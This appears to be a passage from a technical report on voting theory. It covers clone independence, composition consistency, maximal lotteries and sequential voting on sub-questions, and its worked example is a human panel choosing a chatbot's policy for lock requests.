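People can also decide in stages when they rank finished policies instead of answering sub-questions. Suppose a panel of twelve must choose among four draft policies for lock requests. Under drafts a1 and a2 the model answers, and the two differ only in the wording of a warning. Under b it refuses, and under c it first asks why the requester wants to know. The company could put all four drafts to one vote, or it could have the panel first decide whether the model should answer, refuse or ask why, and then settle the wording.

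*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses the following twelve rankings of abstract candidates to show that the choice can matter.

| | 3 people | 2 people | 4 people | 3 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a1 | a2 | b | c |
| Second | a2 | a1 | c | a2 |
| Third | b | b | a2 | a1 |
| Fourth | c | c | a1 | b |

Suppose the company uses the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes each of its ballots to that voter's next choice. With all four drafts on the ballot, a2 is eliminated first with two votes, and both pass to a1. Then c is eliminated with three votes, which also pass to a1, and a1 beats b by eight to four.

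If the panel votes in stages, "answer" has five first places, "refuse" four and "ask" three. "Ask" is eliminated, and "answer" then beats "refuse" by eight to four. The panel then chooses between the two warnings, and a2 wins by nine to three. The one-stage vote eliminated a2 first because few people ranked it first, although three quarters of the panel prefer it to a1.

### The definition

A *clone set* is a group of options that every voter ranks consecutively, such as a1 and a2 here. A single option also counts as a clone set, as does the full list of options. A *decomposition* divides all the options into clone sets that do not overlap, such as {a1, a2}, {b} and {c}. Replacing each of these sets with a single entry on every ballot gives the *summary*.

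The *composition product* is the result of voting in stages. It applies the rule to the summary, applies it again inside each winning set, and collects the winners. If f is the rule, σ the ballots and D the decomposition, then

Π(σ, D) = the union of f(σ restricted to K), over every set K that wins under f in the summary.

A rule is *composition-consistent* if f(σ) = Π(σ, D) for every possible set of ballots σ and every decomposition D of it. The definition covers only neutral rules, which judge options by the ballots and not by the options' names. Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier introduced the axiom in 1996. According to Berker and colleagues, the three seem not to have known that Nicolaus Tideman had published a related axiom nine years earlier, and later writers often called the two axioms "similar" without working out how they were connected.

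### Tideman's weaker requirement

Tideman had discovered the problem at the age of 12, when he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) quote his account in *Cloning in Elections*.

His axiom, *independence of clones*, rules this out. If we delete one member of a clone set, some member of the set must still win if one did before, and every option outside the set must remain a winner or loser as before. Plurality voting, which elects the option with the most first places, violates this axiom on the twelve ballots. Draft b wins with four votes when all four drafts are included, but a1 wins with five when a2 is removed.

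Clones can also help each other. Elkind and colleagues imagine a website whose readers vote for their two favourite cameras. Sixty per cent prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the rest have the opposite order, so everyone votes for Nikon and it wins. If Sony enters two similar models, its supporters vote for both and a Sony wins. The Borda rule, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, has the same weakness. In an example from Berker and colleagues, 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a. When b gains a clone that everyone ranks just below it, a has 124 points and b has 138, so b wins even though most voters prefer a.

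Composition consistency implies independence of clones. Deleting a1 changes the summary only in that the block now contains one draft instead of two. A neutral rule therefore picks the same winning blocks, and composition consistency requires the final winners to come from those blocks. The converse fails because independence of clones, Tideman's axiom, determines which set of clones wins but not which member of that set. For example, the single transferable vote is independent of clones but elects a1 or a2 depending on the number of stages.

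This gives some power to whoever organises the vote. A company that uses the single transferable vote cannot turn an answer into a refusal by adding a second wording, but it can pick the wording by deciding whether to hold a preliminary round. Under a composition-consistent rule, holding a preliminary round would not change which wording wins. A political party could also put its name on the ballot and hold its primary after the election without changing who wins.

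Berker and colleagues also study candidates who can withdraw. They assume that a candidate who cannot win wants the winner to be close to her, meaning that a small clone set contains them both. If the rule is independent of clones, standing is never worse for her than withdrawing, but she may find that hard to believe. Under the single transferable vote, a1 could stand and see c win, if b withdraws, or could withdraw and see a2 win. She can tell that standing is safe only by comparing the two choices case by case. With a composition-consistent rule, the organisers can hold the vote between sets first and ask a1 and a2 whether they are standing only after their set has won. By then it is obvious that standing cannot let c win.

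The assumption that clones like each other does not always hold. Berker and colleagues point out that two extremists from opposite sides form a clone set if every voter ranks them at the bottom.

### Which rules pass

| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda | no | no |
| Single transferable vote | yes | no |
| Schulze | yes | no |
| Split Cycle | yes | no |
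| Ranked Pairs, counting every way of breaking ties | no | no |
| Ranked Pairs, one fixed voter breaks ties | yes | yes |
| Ranked Pairs, counting each voter as tie-breaker | yes | no |
| Uncovered set, Gillies's version | yes | yes |
| Uncovered set, Fishburn's version | no | no |

Schulze, Split Cycle and Ranked Pairs all start from head-to-head majorities but resolve cycles differently. Berker and colleagues compare them on an election with 15 voters, in which x1 and x2 are clones. Six voters rank the candidates x1-x2-y-z, five rank them z-x2-x1-y, two y-z-x1-x2 and two y-z-x2-x1. Each clone beats y by seven votes, y beats z by five, z beats each clone by three, and x1 beats x2 by one.

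Split Cycle finds every cycle of majorities and discards the smallest majority in each. In the cycle x1-y-z-x1, it discards z's win over x1. It also discards x1's win over x2, which is the smallest majority in the longer cycle x1-x2-y-z-x1. Nothing then beats x1 or x2, so the clones tie. The Schulze rule compares chains of majorities, each as strong as its smallest majority. A chain of strength three leads from x1 through y and z to x2, and another of the same strength leads back, so x1's direct win over x2 by one vote has no effect and the clones tie again. In a two-stage vote, both rules would choose the clone set and then x1 alone.

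Ranked Pairs, like the ranked-agenda rule, takes the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts the clones' wins over y and y's win over z, skips z's wins over the clones, and accepts x1's win over x2. So x1 wins, as in a two-stage vote.

The difficulty is how to break ties between majorities of equal size. Tideman's original version elected every option that wins under some way of breaking them, but he and Thomas Zavist later found that this is not even independent of clones. They proposed using one voter's ranking to break all ties, which works because a voter's ranking keeps each clone set together. Berker and colleagues prove that this version is composition-consistent. It is also quick to compute, whereas finding the winners under the original version is NP-hard. But it gives one voter more power than the others. This may rarely matter on a large panel,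 where few margins will be exactly equal, but it could matter often on a panel of three or five.

Giving every voter a turn as tie-breaker and electing all the resulting winners restores equality among voters but loses composition consistency. Suppose one voter ranks a-b-c and the other c-b-a. The first voter's tie-break elects a and the second's elects c, so b loses. But a and b are clones, and in a two-stage vote their set ties with c and then a ties with b, so all three should win. Drawing the tie-breaker at random fails on the same ballots, because a wins with probability one half in a single draw but one quarter when there is a separate draw at each stage.

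The *uncovered set* excludes an option if some rival beats it head to head and every option that beats the rival also beats it. On the twelve ballots, a2 beats a1, and the only draft that beats a2 is c, which also beats a1. The rule therefore excludes a1 and elects a2, b and c. This is the right outcome by the axiom, but the company still has to choose among three drafts. The rule elects a single winner only when there is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other head to head. Peter Fishburn's definition gives the same result as Donald Gillies's when no pair of options ties, but it handles ties differently and fails even independence of clones.

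### Repairing a rule

None of these results gives the company a rule that treats voters equally, usually names one winner and is composition-consistent. Berker and colleagues therefore devised a transformation that makes any neutral rule composition-consistent. A computer finds the clone sets on the ballots and arranges them in a tree, with the full list at the root, smaller clone sets on the branches and single options at the tips. It applies the rule to the branches at the root, moves to the winning branch and repeats this until it reaches a tip. For the twelve ballots, the root has three branches: {a1, a2}, b and c. The transformed single transferable vote picks {a1, a2} and then elects a2.

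Overlapping clone sets need separate treatment. Suppose four drafts differ only in strictness, and every voter ranks them either from lenient to strict or from strict to lenient. Any run of neighbouring drafts is then a clone set, so the drafts can be grouped in several ways. But each voter who prefers the first draft to the second also prefers every earlier draft to every later one, so the procedure only needs to apply the rule to the first two. If the first wins, the procedure selects the first draft. If the second wins, it selects the last. If they tie, it keeps all four. A middle draft can therefore win only as part of a tie, which may disappoint a company that hoped for a compromise. This follows from the axiom itself, since any composition-consistent rule that follows the majority between two options would select the same draft.

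The transformation changes nothing when the only clone sets are trivial or when the rule is already composition-consistent. If the original rule treats voters equally, elects Condorcet winners or always picks a single winner, so does the new one. The transformation can also speed up rules that are slow only when there are many options. If sixty drafts fall into six clone sets of ten with no smaller clone sets inside them, the computer never applies the rule to more than ten options at once.

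The transformation can remove *monotonicity*, the requirement that a winner must not lose because a voter ranks it higher. Berker and colleagues show this with an eleven-ballot example that uses plurality voting.

| | 2 people | 4 people | 2 people | 3 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a1 | a3 | a2 | b |
| Second | a2 | a1 | a3 | a1 |
| Third | a3 | a2 | a1 | a2 |
| Fourth | b | b | b | a3 |

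The three a's are clones and beat b by eight to three. Among the three, a1 wins with five first places. Now suppose one of b's supporters moves a1 to the top, above b. On that ballot b now separates a1 from the other two, so the three are no longer clones. The rule reverts to ordinary plurality, and a3 wins with four votes to a1's three. If a twelfth person with this changed ranking joined the original eleven, a3 would win for the same reason, so a supporter of a1 would do better not to vote. Adding an option with no chance of winning can also change the result if somebody ranks it between two clones.

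Berker and colleagues prove that the transformation preserves weaker versions of these properties, limited to changes that leave the clone sets intact. They justify the limit by assuming that clone sets reflect real similarity between options, so that no realistic change of ballots would break them up. That seems too optimistic for a panel of people. In the example of twelve ballots on lock policies, if one of the three people who rank c first moves b above a1, the clone set disappears and the transformed rule becomes the ordinary single transferable vote. The winner then changes from a2 to a1 because one person ranked a1 lower.

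The axiom has the same gap, because it applies only to options that every voter ranks together. If just one of a thousand participants ranks another option between two near-identical drafts, the axiom no longer applies to that pair. Berker and colleagues accept that exact clone sets are unlikely in political elections. They expect them more often where copies are easy to make, as with text written by a language model, or where the "voters" are benchmarks that score several versions of one system almost alike.

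### Full rankings

A company might want a ranked list of drafts so that it has a second choice if lawyers reject the first. Berker and colleagues extend the axiom to rules that produce rankings. Each clone set must appear in the result as a block, the order of the blocks must match the ranking of the summary, and the order within a block must match a separate vote on its members. They prove that no rule that treats voters equally meets this requirement.

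An example with two voters shows why. If one has the ranking a-b-c and the other c-b-a, every pair of options ties, and a rule that treats voters and options equally must allow both orders of any pair. If a is grouped with b, the axiom allows a-b-c, b-a-c, c-a-b and c-b-a. If b is grouped with c, it allows a-b-c, a-c-b, b-c-a and c-b-a. The axiom requires the result to match both lists, but they differ. This problem doesn't arise when only the winner matters, because either grouping makes all three options winners. Berker and colleagues note that a company can also avoid it by having an odd number of voters, because the two directions of a row then can't tie.

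### Merging two panels

Composition consistency is hard to combine with *population consistency*, which requires a merged panel to choose anything that both of its original panels choose. Population consistency is a slightly weaker form of reinforcement, one of the conditions that single out the median rule.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces the tension between this demand and composition consistency to the eighteenth-century dispute between Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Borda's method is a *scoring rule*, which gives each option points for its position on each ballot and adds them up. An option with the highest total in both panels has the highest total overall, so every scoring rule is population-consistent. Condorcet wanted an option to win whenever it beats every other option head to head. No rule that always meets this requirement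 and selects winners in the usual way is population-consistent.

Scoring rules are not independent of clones. Let s1, s2 and s3 be the points for first, second and third place among three options, and suppose that the majority wins when there are only two options.

- Two voters disagree about a and b, so both win. Now clone a, so that the ballots are a-a′-b and b-a-a′. For b to keep winning, its total of s1 + s3 must be at least a's total of s1 + s2. Third place must therefore be worth at least as much as second.
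- One voter prefers a and two prefer b, so b wins alone. Now clone b, so that the ballots are a-b-b′, b-b′-a and b′-b-a. The totals are s1 + 2s3 for a, s1 + 2s2 for b and s1 + s2 + s3 for b′. Since s3 is at least s2, a is now among the winners, although it lost before.

This argument uses only independence of clones. The one scoring rule that is composition-consistent is the trivial one under which every option always wins.

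Plurality comes closest to composition consistency among the useful scoring rules. Composition consistency has four parts. When a rival gains a clone, winners must keep winning and losers must keep losing. A loser must not win by gaining a clone, and when a winner gains clones, the best of them must win. Under plurality, winners always keep winning when a rival gains a clone, and losers never win by gaining clones of their own. It is the only scoring rule that meets the first of these two requirements, elects the top choice when there is only one voter, and never penalises an option for moving up. But plurality can let a loser win when a rival gains a clone, and can make a winner lose when clones split its votes. Every scoring rule that elects a single voter's top choice has both faults.

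Brandl and colleagues prove that the conflict extends beyond scoring rules to every reasonably decisive rule that selects a set of winners. The result requires some decisiveness because the Pareto rule, which eliminates an option only if there is another that everyone prefers to it, satisfies both axioms but usually leaves many winners.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, give a short proof that needs only independence of clones. They describe six electorates voting on three options and use symmetry, cloning and population consistency to show that two of the options, a and b, must both win in each. By population consistency, a and b must then both win in every mixture of the six. The electorates differ enough for these mixtures to fill a solid region of the space of possible opinions. Inside that region, a small enough shift of opinion cannot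 break the tie, which contradicts decisiveness.

### Lotteries

The argument depends on a tie being the same outcome in all six electorates. If the outcome is a lottery, one electorate might assign alternative *a* a probability of one half and another might assign it two thirds. These are different outcomes, so population consistency does not apply when the two electorates merge.

For lotteries, composition consistency requires that a clone set's probability be divided among its members in the same proportions as in a separate vote on them. *Random dictatorship*, which draws one voter and adopts that person's first choice, fails this test. On the twelve ballots for lock policies, the two warnings, a1 and a2, have a combined probability of 5/12 whether the company uses one stage or two. In a single draw, a1 gets three fifths of that combined probability. If a second draw decided between the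 warnings, a1 would get only a quarter of it, because nine of the twelve people prefer a2. Random dictatorship does satisfy population consistency and independence of clones.

Brandl and colleagues prove that exactly one rule satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. It selects *maximal lotteries*, which Germain Kreweras first considered and Fishburn later studied in detail. Write M(x, y) for the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every option y,

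the sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all options x is at least 0.

If we draw an option from the lottery and compare it with any fixed alternative, the expected margin is never negative. The lottery is the best strategy in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where two players each name an option and the majority margin decides the payment. Such a strategy always exists, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, and there is only one when the number of voters is odd.

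In the lock example, "answer" beats "refuse" by four votes, "refuse" beats "ask" by six, and "ask" beats "answer" by two. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so "answer" gets 6/12, "refuse" gets 2/12 and "ask" gets 4/12. Since a2 beats a1, a2 gets all of the 6/12 assigned to "answer".

| Draft | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
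|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| a2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| b (refuse) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| c (ask first) | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Population consistency follows from the formula because margins add up when two panels merge. If a lottery's expected margin against every option is at least zero in each panel, it is also at least zero in the merged panel. Composition consistency relies on clones having identical margins against everything outside their set, so the contest between them doesn't affect the set's total share.

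Brandl and colleagues think choosing by lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election but would suit small, frequent decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery selects it with probability 1, so the outcome involves no chance. In simulations they cite, which used 15 voters and a spatial model common in political science, a Condorcet winner existed in 98 per cent of cases with three options and 59 per cent with fifty. A company that used this method would have to draw once and publish the result, because if it drew afresh for each request, two users who asked the same question could get different treatment for no reason.

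The original proof described an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt's 2026 paper extends the results to electorates with a finite number of voters, allows irrational probabilities, and assumes less about how smoothly the outcome responds to opinion. Its decisiveness condition requires only that whenever several lotteries tie, adding some single voter can leave just one winning lottery.

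Brandl and Brandt also show that the uniqueness result requires the rule to be decisive and to respect a lone voter's preference between two options. Without the first requirement, a rule could always allow every lottery and still satisfy both axioms. Without the second, it could reverse all the ballots before choosing an outcome. They leave open whether the result still holds for rules whose outcome can change when every ballot is duplicated.

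They also show that the result requires an unlimited supply of possible options. If the number of possible options is fixed at four or more, other rules satisfy both axioms, although any lottery these rules choose must still be approximately maximal. A company that restricts its panel to a permanent list of drafts could use one of those rules. If anyone can submit a new wording, an unlimited supply is a more realistic assumption.

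## Whether voting on sub-questions separately satisfies composition consistency

Composition consistency is a condition on rules that choose among ranked options, but the chatbot panel answers yes-or-no questions. To apply it, we can treat each combination of answers to p and q as one option, which gives four options: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no, with the answer to p first. The model answers only if the panel chooses yes-yes.

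Whether separate majority votes meet the axiom then depends on how the stakeholders rank the combinations, which their answers to p and q do not fully determine. Stakeholder 2 accepts p and rejects q, so yes-no is presumably her first choice. But she might mind being overruled on p more than on q, or mind neither as long as the model refuses. The proofs and calculations below about the stakeholders' rankings are original to this report.

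### When everyone ranks by the same question first

If all three stakeholders care more about p than about q, each ranks every combination that includes their own answer to p above every combination that doesn't.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | yes-yes | yes-no | no-yes | no-no |
| Stakeholder 2 | yes-no | yes-yes | no-no | no-yes |
| Stakeholder 3 | no-yes | no-no | yes-yes | yes-no |

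Combinations that share an answer to p are next to each other in every ranking, so {yes-yes, yes-no} and {no-yes, no-no} are clone sets. Voting on p chooses between the two sets, and voting on q chooses within the winning set. Composition consistency compares this two-stage vote with a single vote on all four options. Any composition-consistent rule that follows the majority between two options must therefore choose the same combination as the separate votes, which here is yes-yes.

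Rules that elect Condorcet winners must also agree with voting on p and then q, whether or not they are composition-consistent. Suppose an odd number of voters all rank the combinations by their answer to p first. Suppose also that a majority prefers answer *a* to p and, once *a* is settled, a majority prefers answer *b* to q. Everyone who prefers *a* ranks both combinations containing *a* above the other two, so a majority prefers *a*-*b* to each of those two. A majority also prefers *a*-*b* to the combination of *a* with the other answer to q, because *b* wins the vote on q. *a*-*b* therefore beats all three rivals head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

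Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, prove a more general version for any number of questions with any number of answers. If all voters rank the questions in the same order of importance, and one answer beats every other at each step, the combination of those answers is the Condorcet winner. They also show that the two-stage vote in the 1996 paper that introduced composition consistency is a special case of voting on questions in order, where the first question is which project to choose and the second is which variant of it. In the vote on lock policies, "answer" was a project and the two warnings were its variants.

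A shared order of importance is a strong assumption. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009) discuss it in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* for elections that fill several offices at once. Even if everyone agrees that the mayor matters more than the police chief, a voter who barely prefers one candidate for mayor may care more about who becomes police chief.

### When voters rank by the verdict or by the reasons

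Now suppose the stakeholders are verdict-oriented. Stakeholder 1 wants the model to answer and ranks yes-yes first. Stakeholders 2 and 3 want it to refuse, so they rank their own judgements first and yes-yes last.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | yes-yes | yes-no | no-yes | no-no |
| Stakeholder 2 | yes-no | no-no | no-yes | yes-yes |
| Stakeholder 3 | no-yes | no-no | yes-no | yes-yes |

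The three combinations that lead to a refusal now form a clone set, and two of the three stakeholders prefer every combination in it to yes-yes. A composition-consistent rule that follows the majority when choosing between two options must therefore choose from that set. Separate majority votes on the stakeholders' honest answers to p and q still produce yes-yes, so voting this way violates composition consistency. Yes-yes is also a *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses to every other head to head.

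The same argument works for any linking rule and any number of sub-questions. If every voter ranks all the combinations that lead to their preferred verdict above the rest, the combinations for each verdict form a clone set. A composition-consistent rule that follows the majority between two options then gives the majority's preferred verdict, as the verdict-based procedure does. With verdict-oriented voters, the premise-based procedure therefore violates composition consistency in every case of the discursive dilemma.

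The axiom also constrains the group's reasons. Among the three refusing combinations, yes-no beats both of the others by two to one, so the company should say that the purpose is legitimate but the answer adds too much to what is public. Stakeholder 1, the only one who wants the model to answer, decides this reason by ranking yes-no above no-yes. If stakeholder 1 had the opposite ranking, no-yes would win.

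Misreporting corrects the verdict but not the reasons for it. If stakeholders 2 and 3 each falsely reject the condition they accept, as verdict-oriented voters have an incentive to do, the separate votes select no-no. This outcome is in the right clone set, but stakeholders 1 and 2 both prefer yes-no. The same kind of mistake occurred when the single transferable vote selected the less popular of two warnings.

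Reason-oriented stakeholders might have these rankings, in which stakeholders 1 and 2 give priority to p and stakeholder 3 to q.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | yes-yes | yes-no | no-yes | no-no |
| Stakeholder 2 | yes-no | yes-yes | no-no | no-yes |
| Stakeholder 3 | no-yes | yes-yes | no-no | yes-no |

No set of two or three combinations appears consecutively in all three rankings, so the only clone sets are trivial and composition consistency does not constrain the result. Yes-yes is still the Condorcet winner, since it beats yes-no and no-yes by two to one and no-no by three to zero, and separate majority votes on the sub-questions select it.

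If stakeholder 2 instead ranks by the verdict while the other two keep their reason-oriented rankings, there is no longer a Condorcet winner, because yes-yes beats yes-no, yes-no beats no-yes, and no-yes beats yes-yes, each by two to one. The axiom still requires nothing in this case.

An outcome can also be unpopular without violating the axiom, as an example from Lang and Xia shows. Two voters rank the combinations yes-no, no-no, yes-yes, no-yes. One ranks them yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes, no-no, and two rank them no-yes, no-no, yes-yes, yes-no. Yes wins on each question by three votes to two, but four of the five voters prefer no-no to the resulting yes-yes. The only clone sets here are trivial, so this outcome doesn't violate composition consistency.

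### Preferences that depend on other answers

Another example from Lang and Xia has the same structure as the verdict-oriented panel. Five residents must decide whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents 1 and 2 | pool only | court only | neither | both |
| Residents 3 and 4 | court only | pool only | neither | both |
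| Resident 5 | both | pool only | court only | neither |

If each resident votes for the parts of their favourite plan, the pool and the court each pass by three to two. The town builds both, which is the worst outcome for four of the five residents. Every resident ranks "both" either first or last, so the other three plans form a clone set, which beats "both" by four to one. Within that set, "pool only" and "court only" form a smaller clone set that everyone prefers to "neither", and "pool only" beats "court only" by three to two. A composition-consistent rule that follows the majority between two options must therefore select "pool only".

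The problem is that residents 1 to 4 want the court if there is no pool and oppose it if there is one. A voter's preferences are *separable* if her preference on each question stays the same however the other questions are settled. Verdict-oriented stakeholders also lack separable preferences. Stakeholder 2 accepts p and wants the group to accept it too if it rejects q. But if the group accepts q, she wants it to reject p, because accepting both would make the model answer.

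*On Candidate-Based Analyses of Assembly Elections* reaches a similar conclusion about elected bodies. If voters care about an assembly because of the laws or economic results it produces, their preferences about its members will not in general be separable. For a panel that cares about what the chatbot does, the sub-questions correspond to the members.

Without separability, voting on each question separately can produce the worst possible result. Benoît and Kornhauser describe an election for two seats with three candidates each. Half the voters have a favourite pair that includes candidate A for the first seat, and the other half have a favourite pair that includes candidate B for the second. No other candidate gets more than a quarter of the votes, so A and B win, although every voter ranks that pair last.

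Political scientists have proposed two main remedies for these "multiple-election paradoxes". Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker studied votes in which the winning combination of answers is the one the fewest voters chose. This happened in the negligence case, where a majority accepted each of the three conditions but no judge accepted all three. They recommended voting on whole combinations instead.

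Lang and Xia accept that this works in principle, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. A dinner menu with four courses and six choices for each has 1,296 combinations, too many for anyone to rank. If people name only their favourite, each menu may get only one vote. A chair could shorten the list, but the choice of which menus to leave out could determine the result.

Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou recommended keeping the separate votes but holding them in sequence, with each result announced before the next vote.

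### Voting in sequence

If the town votes on the pool first, residents 1, 2 and 5 pass it. Residents 1 to 4 then reject the court, and the town builds only the pool. If it votes on the court first, it builds only the court. Either order avoids building both, but voting on the court first gives an outcome that three of the five residents like less than "pool only", so it still violates composition consistency.

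The verdict-oriented stakeholders also get the refusal they want. Whichever of p and q they vote on first passes, and stakeholders 2 and 3 then reject the other. The order no longer affects what the model does, but it determines the company's published reason. Another problem, for a group that is supposed to be making judgements, is that once p has passed, stakeholder 3 votes against q even though they believe q. In the theory of voting on preferences this is an honest vote, because stakeholder 3 prefers yes-no to yes-yes, but in judgement aggregation it is a false report.

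These results assume that people begin by voting for part of their favourite combination, without looking ahead. Xia, Conitzer and Lang's *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* instead models the sequence as a game between perfectly rational voters who know one another's preferences. Verdict-oriented stakeholders who reasoned this way would choose yes-no whichever question came first. With q first, they would foresee that accepting q leads to no-yes and rejecting it leads to yes-no. Stakeholders 1 and 2 prefer yes-no, so both would reject q, although stakeholder 1 believes it. The votes would therefore reveal even less about what the panel thinks.

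Voting in sequence protects the group less well when there are more questions. It avoids a Condorcet loser because people know all the other results when they cast the final vote, but earlier votes lack this safeguard. Lang and Xia give an example with three questions in which voters who do not look ahead end up with yes-yes-yes, although they would all prefer any of the four combinations that begin with no.

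Lang and Xia's own solution is to vote in sequence only when the questions can be ordered so that everyone's preference on each question may depend on the answers to earlier questions, but not later ones. For a meal, this means choosing the main course before the wine, since someone may want red wine with meat and white with fish. The condition is weaker than separability. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four combinations of p and q, eight are separable and twelve allow a vote on p first. Only eight of those twelve place both combinations with one answer to p above both with the other, so people can sensibly vote in sequence even when the questions do not produce clone sets.

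A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, records preferences of this kind. This diagram has an arrow from one question to another wherever the first affects what the voter wants on the second, and a table for each question listing her preferred answers in each case. A diner's network would have an arrow from the main course to the wine, and the table for wine would list red with meat and white with fish. The network need not show whether she would rather have her favourite main course with the wrong wine or her second choice with the right one. A sequence of votes doesn't use that comparison, so the networks contain enough information to find the winner. But composition consistency depends on such comparisons, because they determine which combinations are next to each other in a ranking.

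No voting order suits all the verdict-oriented stakeholders. Stakeholder 2 would need to vote on q first because her preference on p depends on q, but stakeholder 3's preference on q depends on p. Xia, Conitzer and Lang calculate in *Voting on Multiattribute Domains with Cyclic Preferential Dependencies* that, with *m* yes/no questions, the share of possible rankings that fit any order is at most *m*!/2^(2^(*m*−2)). With seven questions, this is less than one in 850,000. Real preferences are more regular than randomly drawn rankings, so the figure exaggerates the practical problem, but a single voter with a different order is enough to break the condition.

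They propose a rule that allows any pattern of dependence. It compares only combinations that differ in one answer, draws an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, and chooses winners from the resulting diagram. For the verdict-oriented stakeholders, yes-no and no-yes each beat yes-yes and no-no. Yes-no and no-yes differ in both answers, so the rule never compares them directly, and they tie under a standard way of choosing winners from the diagram. The company then refuses without knowing which reason to give, whereas composition consistency requires yes-no to be the only winner. Lang and Xia warn that this more general approach can also require very long ballots and a lot of computation.

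### What a sequence inherits from its component votes

Lang and Xia ask whether good voting rules for the individual questions make a good rule for the whole decision when a suitable order exists. The table gives their results for ballots that fit the order.

| Property | What it requires | Does the sequence have it if every component rule does? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Only the ballots matter, not who cast them | yes |
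| Reinforcement | If two panels choose the same outcome, so does the combined panel | yes |
| Condorcet consistency | An option that beats all others head to head wins | yes |
| Avoiding Condorcet losers | An option that loses to all others never wins | yes, and one such component is enough |
| Monotonicity | Moving the winner up a ballot never makes it lose | yes, and only the last component matters |
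| Neutrality | The rule treats all combinations alike | no |
| Efficiency | The rule never chooses a combination if everyone prefers the same alternative | no |
| Participation | Nobody gets a better result by abstaining | no |
| Strategy-proofness | Nobody gains by misreporting | no |

The result for monotonicity follows from the restriction on ballots. If a voter moves a single combination up her ranking and the new ranking still fits the order, she can have changed her mind only about the last question. The votes on earlier questions are unaffected, so the rules used for them need not be monotonic.

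Participation fails because a voter can get her way on one question and still end up with a worse overall result than if she had abstained. In Lang and Xia's example, two voters choose one of three main options and then settle a detail by majority. When a third person joins, her favourite main option wins, but the other two then outvote her on the detail. She likes the resulting combination less than the one they would have chosen without her.

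Even a voter whose own preferences are separable can gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose she ranks the combinations yes-yes, no-yes, yes-no, no-no. If the other two voters will support yes on the second question only when the result of the first is no, voting honestly for yes on the first can lead to yes-no, her third choice. By voting no, she gets no-yes, her second choice. When everyone's preferences are separable, however, a majority vote on each yes/no question is strategy-proof, because the result of one vote never changes how anyone votes on another.

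### Three or more sub-questions

With two yes/no questions and an odd number of voters, voting on each question separately satisfies composition consistency if preferences are separable. Non-trivial clone sets can then arise in only two ways. If everyone gives priority to the same question, the earlier proof shows that separate majority votes elect the Condorcet winner. Otherwise, every voter's first choice is either a particular combination or its exact opposite, such as yes-yes or no-no. More than half the voters must then share a first choice, which wins both votes and beats every other combination head to head. A Condorcet winner's clone set also wins the first stage of any two-stage vote, and the Condorcet winner then wins within the set, so the axiom requires any rule that elects Condorcet winners to choose it.

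With three questions, separability is not enough. Benoît and Kornhauser imagine three voters electing a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, with candidates A and B for each office.

| | Sheriff | Judge | Fire chief | Most important office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | B | A | A | sheriff |
| Voter 2 | A | B | A | judge |
| Voter 3 | A | A | B | fire chief |
| Majority | A | A | A | |

The A candidates win every office by two to one. Suppose each voter prefers any team with their favourite in the office they care about most to any team without. Then all three voters would prefer the three B candidates to the three winners. The votes follow the same pattern as in the negligence case. If each judge cared most about the condition they rejected, all three would rather have the panel reject every condition than accept every one.

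Separate majority votes also violate composition consistency in this example. Of the eight possible teams, each voter ranks the all-B team fourth, as the worst team that includes their favourite for the most important office, and the all-A team fifth, as the best team without that favourite. The two teams are therefore next to each other in every ranking and form a clone set. Everyone prefers the all-B team to the all-A team, so a composition-consistent rule that respects a unanimous choice between two options cannot elect the all-A team, but separate majority votes do.

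Benoît and Kornhauser prove that if there are at least three offices, or two offices and at least three candidates for one of them, the only efficient method that fills each office separately is dictatorship, even if all voters have separable preferences. The exception is two offices with two candidates each. Majority voting is then efficient if the number of voters is odd, because at least one voter is in both majorities and gets their favourite team. The chatbot panel falls under this exception as long as p and q are its only sub-questions and its members' preferences are separable. Splitting q in two would take the panel outside the exception.

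Benoît and Kornhauser also analyse elections in which candidates choose their positions to win votes and voters anticipate the consequences. They find that even then, with at least three offices, any non-dictatorial method that never penalises a candidate for gaining support can elect a team that everyone likes less than another possible team.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the size of the group and the number of possible outcomes. Benoît and Kornhauser concede that with thousands of voters and few possible teams, nearly every team will be somebody's favourite, so the result will be efficient in the technical sense. A small stakeholder panel is less protected against an inefficient result, and so is a large panel with many sub-questions, because there are then far more combinations than voters.

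An efficient outcome can still be a poor one. In another of their examples, four groups of almost equal size fill two offices, each with three candidates and each won by the candidate with the most votes. Every voter ranks the winning pair seventh out of nine. A different pair beats every alternative head to head, and it would have won if each office had been filled by a rule that elects Condorcet winners. The poor outcome is therefore partly due to the rule used for each office. In the election of the sheriff, judge and fire chief, by contrast, no rule could fix the outcome without overriding the majority on some office.

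### Neutrality and restricted ballots
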